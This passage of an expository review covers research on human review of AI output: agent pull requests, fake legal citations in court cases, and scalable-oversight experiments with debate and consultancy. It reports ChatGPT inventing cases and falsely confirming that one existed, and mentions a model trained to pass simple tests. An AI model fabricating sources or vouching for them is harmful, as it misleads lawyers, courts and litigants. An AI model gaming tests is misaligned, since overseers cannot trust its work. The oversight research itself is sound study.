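Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, studied new functions that do the same job as one the project already has, a fault that tidy code can easily hide. Such a duplicate works and passes its tests, but it causes trouble later if someone corrects one copy without knowing about the other. If the laboratory already had a correct retest function, for example, the agent's version would duplicate it and also be wrong.

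To find duplicates with different wording, the researchers used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers. Functions that do similar things get similar lists. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any existing function in the project. In 617 pull requests to one project, crewAI, the average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

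The difference is large, but it comes from a single project. A pull request with many new functions also has more chances to score high, because the measure takes the highest similarity. Huang and colleagues do not report adjusting for this, so some of the gap could reflect how many functions agents add.

Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments from 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Pull requests from AI agents drew more neutral, joyful and sad comments, while those from people drew more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers conclude that AI code looks plausible enough to hide its redundancy, so reviewers don't object.

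The tone of a comment is a poor measure of scrutiny, though. A neutral comment like "This should be `>=`, because the rule includes 50" catches a mistake, which an angry remark about indentation does not. Reviewers may also see little point in getting angry with a program. The classifier was trained on general English, which uses words like "kill" and "abort" differently from programmers. Reviewers who approve code without commenting leave nothing to classify. The researchers measured redundancy in one project and sentiment across all of them, and did not test whether reviewers were kinder to the pull requests that contained duplicates.

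### Where reviewers look when a label says AI

An eye tracker gives a more direct measure of attention. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations each review four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code. The researchers took it from pre-October 2021 versions of two well-known projects and planted faults in it.

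Two of the four files had a header that attributed certain segments to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI and gave a date and the supposed prompt. The researchers rotated these labels so that some participants saw a segment with the label and others saw it without. They recorded how long people's eyes rested on each segment and how far their eyes jumped between rests. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading.

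Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about five seconds (a third) on a six-line segment and about 15 seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line segment, but it made little difference on very simple code. The length of the jumps did not change, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

Twenty of the 32 programmers said they had applied the same standards to all the code. The other 12 had changed what they looked for, depending on what they expected from AI. Those who trusted it more expected sound logic and looked for poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One game developer said that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but looks suspicious if an AI did.

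Fourteen participants also used the prompt in the header. Some read it first to learn what the code was for, while others went back and forth between it and the code to check whether they matched. That check could catch the nitrate mistake if the prompt included the laboratory's rule.

The extra seconds may not all reflect suspicion of AI. The screen highlighted the header and the labelled code but not unlabelled code, so the highlighting itself could have attracted attention. Khojah and colleagues also did not score how many planted faults people found. A reviewer who spends 60% longer on a segment may find more faults or only reread the same lines.

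### Lower trust and higher demands

When asked directly, most reviewers say they are harder on AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. About half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and ones written mainly by AI.

| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
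|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve such a change and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Overall, 64.9% of the programmers gave AI pull requests less initial trust, and 61.1% said they needed more evidence before approving them. They reported using about three kinds of check whether AI or a person had written the code, but they chose different ones. More of them ran or inspected the tests when AI had written the code (65.0% against 52.1%), even though fewer treated passing tests as sufficient. The nitrate example shows why both can be sensible. A reviewer who reads the test can see what the author believed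 about the value 50, but a passing result shows only that the code matches that belief.

Asked what made AI pull requests harder to approve, 158 people described a difficulty. The most common, at 40.5%, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project and its constraints. Another 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but was wrong. (People could give several reasons.)

These are reports of what people think they do. The questionnaire put the two versions of each question on the same page, with the human version first, which invites people to contrast them. Even so, more than a third said they trusted AI pull requests at least as much as human ones.

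### Distrust in surveys and approval in practice

Records of actual reviews seem to show a different pattern. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub during roughly the first seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining reviews contained only comments. Reviewers averaged 1.01 comments on specific lines in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth.

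Yu and colleagues think reviewers were becoming habituated to agents' pull requests, approving more out of routine and inspecting less. They point out that approval of people's pull requests to the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving, which could also explain the rise in approvals.

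Suppose a reviewer approves 50% of sound pull requests and 10% of faulty ones, and half of all requests are sound. She approves

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

Her overall approval rate alone can't show whether the agents have improved or her review has become less reliable. If the agents improve until two-thirds of their requests are sound, she approves 36.7% without changing her standards. She also approves 36.7% if half the requests are still sound but she starts approving 23.4% of the faulty ones, which is more than double her previous false acceptance rate.

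The fall in comments is inconclusive, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues also found that approval was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which is some evidence against a general improvement in agents. But each reviewer's count rises over time, and their colleagues may have been learning to give the agent better instructions over the same period.

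In Agarwal and colleagues' own GitHub data, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result, although Agarwal and colleagues present it as the opposite. More pull requests can receive a review while the average review becomes lighter, and the two datasets overlap by only a few months.

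It is also unclear what should count as a review. On average across projects, the author was the only person who took part in the discussion in 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones. For agent pull requests, "the author" means the person who instructed the agent. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent is regarded as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is regarded as a tool. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counts pull requests without comments as unreviewed, but acknowledges that someone may have read and approved them without commenting.

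Reviewers may also distrust AI pull requests as a group without marking down the particular code in front of them. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to rate four pieces of code, with a note saying whether the author had used AI. The note did not detectably change their ratings of the code or its author. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and some may have missed the note. Even so, the result may help reconcile the evidence, because Rahman and colleagues' respondents were probably thinking of typical AI pull requests, which many described as sprawling and written without knowledge of the project. A short, tidy function may not arouse the same distrust.

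The apparent conflict between the survey and the records is partly due to measurement. Reviewers approved only about a third of the time even in their later reviews, and in January 2025 they approved AI agents' pull requests less often than people's. Initial distrust followed by growing acceptance would fit both the survey and the records. To find out whether the acceptance was deserved, a study would have to follow the same reviewers, record both their trust and their decisions, and include pull requests with known faults.

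### What reviewers ask for

Rahman and colleagues also asked which two things, supplied in advance, would most help people review efficiently.

| Supplied with the pull request | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement of intent and constraints | 70.3% | 47.7% |
| Summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 11.7% | 35.6% |
| Statement that "I can explain and maintain this change" | 16.3% | 33.9% |
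| Smaller changes submitted in stages | 40.2% | 33.5% |
| Named maintenance owner | 13.8% | 12.6% |

**Validation by a person.** Reviewers want someone to have understood the code before it reaches them, and many projects already require this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey, cites a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose AI use. But the value of such a requirement depends on what the person checks. Someone who runs the nitrate test, sees it pass and declares the function validated has added nothing. "I compared the boundary with the laboratory's rule" is more useful, because the reviewer then knows what the person checked and what she may have left out.

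A clear statement of intent would help most with the nitrate function, since it could include the rule. Respondents chose a statement of intent more than any other item for AI pull requests, but fewer chose it than for human ones. They had to choose two items, so the drop may mean only that other needs had become more urgent.

A test gives independent evidence only if its expected answers come from a source other than the code. The nitrate function needs a test whose author has read the rule but not the function. That author could be another AI model, although two models, like two people, might misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. Rahman and colleagues suggest that review tools should distinguish tests an AI generated from tests whose expected answers someone has checked. This seems a good idea, and the nitrate example shows how it would help, but none of these studies measured how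 many more faults it would catch.

The survey gives mixed support for making changes smaller. The share of respondents who said the size of a change affected their initial trust rose from 45.0% for human pull requests to 57.7% for AI ones. But demand for smaller, staged changes did not rise, and the slight fall shown in the table could be due to chance. A small change gives a reviewer more time for each line, which helps if she is short of time but not if she doesn't know the rule she needs to apply. It can also make duplicates harder to spot, because the existing function is probably in a file that the pull request doesn't touch.

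Unclear ownership would make 29.3% of respondents pause the review of an AI pull request, twice the share for a human one. Respondents were about as likely to require a named maintenance owner for AI pull requests as for human ones, but twice as likely to require someone to say that they could explain and maintain the change. Reviewers apparently want a person who can answer questions, which a name in a form doesn't guarantee.

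Butler and colleagues also varied the supposed author's job title. Engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it was attributed to a "Principal" engineer than when it was attributed to an engineer at the most junior level. The differences were small (0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations), and the number of comments did not change. Putting a senior engineer's name on AI code could therefore make it look better without improving it. Review tools could avoid this by leaving out job titles or showing the owner's name only after the reviewer has given a verdict.

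### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests whether polish makes programmers accept faulty code. There seems to be no controlled experiment that varies the polish of code while keeping its defects the same, though older research on readability may contain one. In the closest study, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a suggested revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label credited a person or an AI, while controlling for whether the suggestion was correct. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the code was complex, but the label had no detectable effect.

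A complex function can still be polished, with excellent names and comments, but the result casts some doubt on the theory that clean code makes reviewers less careful. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, too, reviewers mistakenly approved more programs after the model was trained to pass simple tests, even though its programs became harder to read. Clean code might make reviewers less careful, as practitioners say, but it might also make a wrong symbol easier to see. The two effects could cancel out, or one could dominate for experts and the other for beginners.

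An experiment could test whether tidy code makes people review less carefully or mainly helps them read it. It would use four versions of the same function, tidy or untidy and correct or faulty. Each reviewer would see one version, and half the reviewers would also get the written rule. If tidiness makes people review less carefully, they should spend less time on the tidy faulty version than on the untidy faulty one and accept it more often. If tidiness mainly helps people read, they should accept the tidy faulty version less often than the untidy faulty one, at least when they have the rule. The experiment needs the correct versions to show whether tidiness changes people's ability to tell correct code from faulty code or only makes them more willing to approve everything.

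The comment "Over the retest limit" is tidy, but it also restates the mistake, so removing it would change the content as well as the polish. The untidy version would need a comment that makes the same false statement in clumsier words.

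## Invented legal citations that passed lawyers and judges

Courts keep what lawyers file and what judges sign, so a false citation can often be traced from the person who first relied on it to the person who caught it. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim in a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. The airline replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. On 1 March 2023, his lawyers filed a response arguing that a bankruptcy could extend the deadline. It cited and quoted court decisions, at least six of which ChatGPT had invented.

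### Two lawyers and a case they could not find

Judge Castel (2023) writes in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in state courts and had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service. He had never used ChatGPT before and took it for a kind of "super search engine". He first asked it to argue his client's side, then to supply supporting cases, then to show him more. It gave him summaries and excerpts. He quoted from these without having the full text of any decision it had generated.

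Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and major grammatical errors and did not open any of the cases it cited. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed his research would be reliable.

The airline's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca obtained extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. He then signed a second statement that Schwartz had written and submitted it with copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions.

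By then Schwartz had looked for the full text of one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and had not found it. "My reaction was, ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere," he testified. He thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case existed and was in two standard legal databases. Schwartz first said this exchange had misled him, and later said it had confirmed his suspicions. The lawyers admitted what had happened only on 25 May, after Castel had asked why he should not punish them. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, fined them $5,000, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted it in March or April.

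### What gave the invented opinions away

Castel accepted that the excerpts had some surface traits of real decisions, but he called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The opinion began with Susan Varghese's claim over a man's death, then became Anish Varghese's complaint about being left off an overbooked flight. His bankruptcy changed type without explanation, and the opinion stopped without a conclusion. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confused the District of Columbia with Washington State and cited itself as a precedent.

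A lawyer who read the excerpts closely could have noticed these faults, but current models write more coherently than the ChatGPT of early 2023, so a reader can't count on finding such faults now. The citation is a better thing to check. Schwartz cited *Varghese* as 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), which means a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, printed at page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. The citation had the right form, but that volume and page belong to *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different court decided. The docket number on the excerpt belonged to a third case.

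Schwartz said the cases had "various indicia of reliability such as case captions", along with judges from the right courts and analysis that sounded authentic. The fixed form of a citation is a style cue, and it was a good one before language models because a lawyer who wrote down a volume and page number had usually taken them from the decision itself or from someone who had read it. Inventing them would have been foolish, since any opponent could quickly expose the lie. A language model can produce the same form by continuing a familiar pattern of text, even when no such decision exists. A ranked list of diagnoses may win doctors' trust in a similar way, but unlike a citation, it doesn't point to a document that would settle whether it is right.

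### False citations in judges' orders

In many American courts, the side that wins a motion drafts the order and the judge signs it. A lawyer's unchecked citation can then become part of a ruling. In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a trial court to reopen her divorce. Her husband had announced the case by public notice, and she said he had not made a proper effort to find her. The court refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases.

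In *Shahid v. Esaam*, appeals judge Watkins (2025) noted that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have written the trial judge's order, which relied on two fictitious cases she had cited earlier. Shahid pointed out the fictitious cases on appeal. Lynch's reply ignored this, and 11 of its 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. She cited one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees that Georgia law does not allow. Appeals courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, but the two fictitious cases in the order rebutted that presumption. The court ordered a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could. It made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order.

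On the same day, 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities case with misattributed quotations. In a letter written for the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Neals (2025) explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which broke a rule he had given his staff verbally and the policy of the intern's law school. Someone then published an early draft before it had gone through the usual reviews and citation check. After defence lawyers wrote to him on 22 July, Neals withdrew the opinion and put his rule in writing.

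Two days before that letter, a federal judge in Mississippi, Henry Wingate, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case, according to MeriTalk. Wingate (2025) told the Senate that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that this too was an early draft that had missed its review. He now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of every cited case. The printed copies would expose an invented precedent, but staff would still need to check the case file to catch an invented witness.

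In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an injunction that Wingate had issued in the same dispute and gave the case to another judge. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that Wingate's orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case.

### A murder case in 2026

Hannah Payne's case seems to have had more at stake than any other documented case from 2026. She had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and had asked for a new trial. The trial judge denied her request in an order that the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had drafted with AI. Leslie had also used AI to draft her briefs, and she did not check the citations. At least nine citations in the order were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point, according to the Supreme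 Court of Georgia's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026). The trial judge issued the order in September 2025, less than three months after *Shahid*, also a Georgia case.

The justices questioned Leslie about the errors at a hearing in March 2026, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. She said she did not believe the citations had been in the version she prepared. The justices pointed out that her own briefs cited the same cases, and she later admitted using AI and listed twelve more citations that did not support her arguments. The court suspended her from practising before it for six months, threw out the order, and barred lawyers from either side from drafting the new one. It did not overturn Payne's conviction, but she had to wait for a new decision on whether she would get another trial.

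| Case | Who let the errors through | Who raised them |
|---|---|---|
| Mata | Two lawyers | The opposing lawyers, after two weeks |
| Shahid | Husband's lawyer, trial judge | The wife, on appeal |
| Neals's opinion | Intern, judge's staff | Defence lawyers, after three weeks |
| Wingate's first order | Law clerk, judge's staff | The state's lawyers, within three days |
| Payne | Prosecutor, trial judge | The state's highest court, after six months |

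In four of the five cases, the opposing side raised the errors, and it had an obvious reason to look. That protection fails if the opponent is careless too. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which the lawyers on both sides had used AI. The protection is also weak for people without a lawyer, who may not know how to look up a case.

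### Trust in the form, or no check at all

These records show that people let false citations through, but not always why. LoDuca opened none of the cases, and his mistake was mainly to trust a colleague he had known for decades. The correct format of the citations may also have misled him, since he was looking for anything "untoward" and they would have looked normal. Neals and Wingate both said that their drafts had skipped review, so no reviewer at that stage could have been fooled. Neither judge explained in his letter what the intern or the clerk thought of the text. The two Georgia opinions do not establish how closely the trial judges read the orders they signed.

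Schwartz is the clearest example of someone who trusted a citation because of its form, since he searched for a case, failed to find it, and still assumed it was real. But he also believed that ChatGPT was a search engine, which would have made him trust a badly formatted citation too. His account may also be unreliable, because he gave it to a judge who could punish him and who rejected parts of it.

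A Californian case gives some evidence about a more attentive reader. Two law firms filed a brief with AI-generated research that neither had checked, and Judge Wilner found that at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. According to techyes' *Judge slams lawyers ai bogus research*, he wrote that the bogus material had almost ended up in one of his own orders, which suggests it seemed sound to him until he looked it up. To separate the two explanations properly, researchers could give lawyers briefs in which some invented cases have full citations and others only a vague description, and record which ones they look up.

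### Looking up a case and reading it

Whichever explanation is right, looking up the citations would have exposed the invented cases. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and see the decision. The search takes a minute and needs little legal knowledge, and the quality of the model's prose can't affect the result. Few other AI errors are so easy to catch. The toxicologist would need a week to recompute her threshold dose, and only someone who knows the laboratory's rule would notice the wrong symbol in the nitrate function.

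The search has to use a source other than the model, unlike Schwartz's question to ChatGPT. The person checking also has to compare names, because an invented number often leads to some other real case. And a successful search proves only that the case exists. The text of *Varghese* itself cited six cases that did not exist as cited and six real ones that did not contain the quoted words or support the argument. The three kinds of error need different checks:

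| Error | Example in *Varghese* | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, whose citation leads to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | Looking up the citation |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Words about the Montreal Convention that are not in *El Al v. Tseng* | Searching the decision for the words |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | *Kaiser Steel v. W. S. Ranch*, which does not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue | Reading the decision |

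Even the *Kaiser Steel* error is fairly easy to spot, because the decision is about a different subject. The hardest errors to spot cite a case on the right subject that decided the opposite or mentioned the point only in passing. A hurried reader may recognise the topic and move on, as some of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study may have done with CORA's citations.

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and each takes one minute to look up and 20 minutes to read. Looking them all up takes half an hour, while reading them takes ten hours. A reviewer with half an hour can find every invented case but could read only one or two decisions in that time, so they will miss most errors of the third kind.

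A careless correction can also make an error harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that lawyers in an Oregon case deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup. A simple search would no longer find anything wrong in either document.

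Specialist legal tools retrieve real decisions before they answer, which should reduce invented cases. They still produce false material in 17% to 33% of answers, according to 2025 research cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). If more of the cases they cite are real, lawyers will have to catch more of the remaining errors by reading those cases.

### How many cases courts have found

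*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to count all fake citations. On 10 October 2026, the list had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. In late December 2025 it had 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

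Most of the American entries (885) involve people representing themselves. Vaquill counted 587 involving lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. Only 116 of these are marked as leading to a professional sanction, and many entries record no more than a warning.

We can't calculate a false acceptance rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed or how many lawyers removed before filing. The numbers probably also undercount errors that take longer to find. An analysis on Social Science Space found that invented citations were the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025, ahead of misrepresented precedents. That may be because models invent cases more often than they misdescribe them, or because invented cases are easier to catch.

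### What courts now require

American federal courts already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and Castel punished the lawyers in *Mata* under that rule. Some newer rules are more specific. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. After *Payne*, a court in Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring lawyers to disclose AI use in their motions, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026). The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule for all its cases but decided against it.

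Florida's rule names the task that the lawyer has to do. Disclosure only adds a source label to the whole document, which doesn't tell a judge which citation is false. It also depends on lawyers knowing that they have used AI. An English prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court in a case reported in November 2026, and it apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

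Some appeals courts have also told judges to check what they sign. In *Payne*, Georgia's justices urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully because AI may have helped write them. Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that a California court warned that judges must verify authorities before signing, after a court commissioner approved an order with fake citations in a dispute over a dog.

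There is little evidence that any of this works. American cases involving lawyers have increased every year since *Mata*, but lawyers' use of AI has also grown and courts have become more alert, so the rate per filing could have risen or fallen. Fines do not deter everyone. A federal judge fined the lawyer Raja Rajan $5,000 for unverified citations after an earlier $2,500 fine for the same thing, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI*. Signing a filing under penalty of perjury did not make LoDuca check the citations either.

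Neals and Wingate already had a citation check, but their staff could publish a draft without it. A court could prevent this by having its filing system look up every citation before accepting a document from a lawyer or a judge. The court could also use the software to test the new rules, by comparing random samples of filings from before and after a rule took effect. However, the software would count only the invented cases, and someone would still have to read the real ones.

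## Human judges in scalable oversight experiments

A lawyer can look up a citation and a radiologist can go back to the scan, but much of the work that developers want AI to do has no such check, or the check would take too long. Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, often by having AI systems argue about the work or criticise it.

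Most scalable oversight methods end with a person deciding what to believe. If that person favours whatever sounds right, the method's result will be biased in the same way. Developers also hope to train models on these judgments, and training can amplify a small bias among judges, though researchers dispute how strongly ordinary RLHF does this.

### One question argued both ways

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the true answer tends to win. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

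Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions such as what American policy on supersonic airliners was in the 1970s. One statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The other is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable. The study counts the first as true. The debate goes as follows:

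1. The judge picks a statement and rates her confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each write an opening argument of up to 100 words, without seeing the other's. One points out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that American regulators prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973. The other argues that government research had failed to produce a reliable supersonic aircraft, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.
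3. Each copy reads the other's argument and responds, for three rounds in all.
4. The judge picks a statement again.

In consultancy, the judge would hear only one of these cases. If the consultant had to defend the second statement, the judge might never hear about Concorde.

Opening arguments can contain style cues. In a consultancy, the judge has no opposing argument to compare with a confident wrong one. In a debate, both sides come from the same model and are about equally polished, so polish should give neither side much advantage. But one side may still have better material for an authoritative-sounding argument. Names and dates look like evidence, and this study's rules forbade judges to look them up. The remark about banning something that doesn't exist sounds decisive, although it assumes the point in dispute.

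The side with the "true" statement also made a mistake, because a ban in 1973 could not have constrained an existing market if Concorde entered service in 1976. The "false" statement is partly true, since the American government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped paying in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and had no experts verify them.

None of the oversight experiments below varied the style of an argument while keeping its content the same. They can show whether a method helps judges find the right answer, but not how many of the remaining mistakes come from polished prose.

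### Debates about a passage the judge couldn't read

The early successes came from experiments with reading-comprehension questions. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) hid a long passage from the judges but let the debaters quote from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar set-up, and their human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, however, judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate, so persuasive skill seems to have helped judges only when both sides had it.

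Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with weak language models and added tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly. Part of the earlier gain therefore probably came from debaters showing the judge useful parts of the hidden passage, rather than from the judge evaluating arguments better.

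Consultancy was also an easy method to beat, because the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers that a consultant argues for and 70% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

If the consultant instead argues for the answer it prefers, and is right 75% of the time, the same judge scores

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%.

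The judge is no better at spotting errors than before and would get the same 75% by accepting everything. Researchers call this second arrangement open consultancy. It is closer to how people use chatbots and harder for other methods to outperform.

### Judges who know the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used open consultancy as their baseline. They began with data from Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), who had found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than they or the model did alone. This simple oversight method therefore appeared to work.

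On the exam questions in that study, however, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

That strategy can beat both partners without catching a single error that the person couldn't have corrected from memory. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her 47.5%. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. Together they score

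30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%.

Now suppose a better model gets 90% right, including everything the judge knows. She accepts all of its errors, so the pair also scores 90%.

Conversation length is only indirect evidence for this account. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so a conversation may be long just because the question was difficult. Bowman's participants also beat the model on reading-comprehension questions, where accuracy was unrelated to the number of messages.

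For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. The 192 participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, but couldn't look anything up. The researchers told them that the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation.

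Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that participants would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer. Participants who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant.

Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. Participants' final answers were right on 72 of these 192 questions, so the false acceptance rate was about 62%. Oversight contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20, the model's responses included arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants elicited contradictions from the model, pieced together the answer from its responses, or both. These methods worked on GPT-3.5 but would fail against a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

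On the questions where the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who hadn't (p < .001), though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis. The arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer in general. If people had only become more cautious, and no better at telling right from wrong, their accuracy should have fallen where the model was right, but the study found no such loss. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, the arguments raised accuracy there by about 16 points, a much larger gain than the overall average shows.

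The second experiment gave people better conditions for checking. 106 freelancers based in Britain each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. For example, the list for a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" began with the meanings of two Lojban verbs.

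| Help | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | About half of 106 | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and list of things to look up | About half of 106 | 73% |
| No AI | 10 | 73% |

The lists did not help. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful to a non-expert, which may be why. The ten people without AI were too few for a firm comparison, but two of them scored higher than all 106 others.

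Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Some increase is reasonable, because claims that survive checking deserve more trust. But correct reasoning should lower a person's confidence in wrong answers on average. Suppose an explanation makes five claims, and one of them is false whenever the conclusion is wrong. A reader who starts out 75% confident checks three at random. If the answer is wrong, she has a 60% chance of finding the false claim, and her confidence drops to zero. Otherwise it rises to

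0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 88%.

Her average confidence in wrong answers is then 0.4 × 88% = 35%, less than half of what it was. Recchia and colleagues' participants instead became more confident in wrong answers. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have counted each confirmed detail in the answer's favour and overlooked the evidence against it. Misleading web pages could also have contributed. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent the effect. The toxicologist's four genuine citations could similarly reassure her about the other sixteen.

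In the 2026 AAAI conference version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

### A study in which debate helped people

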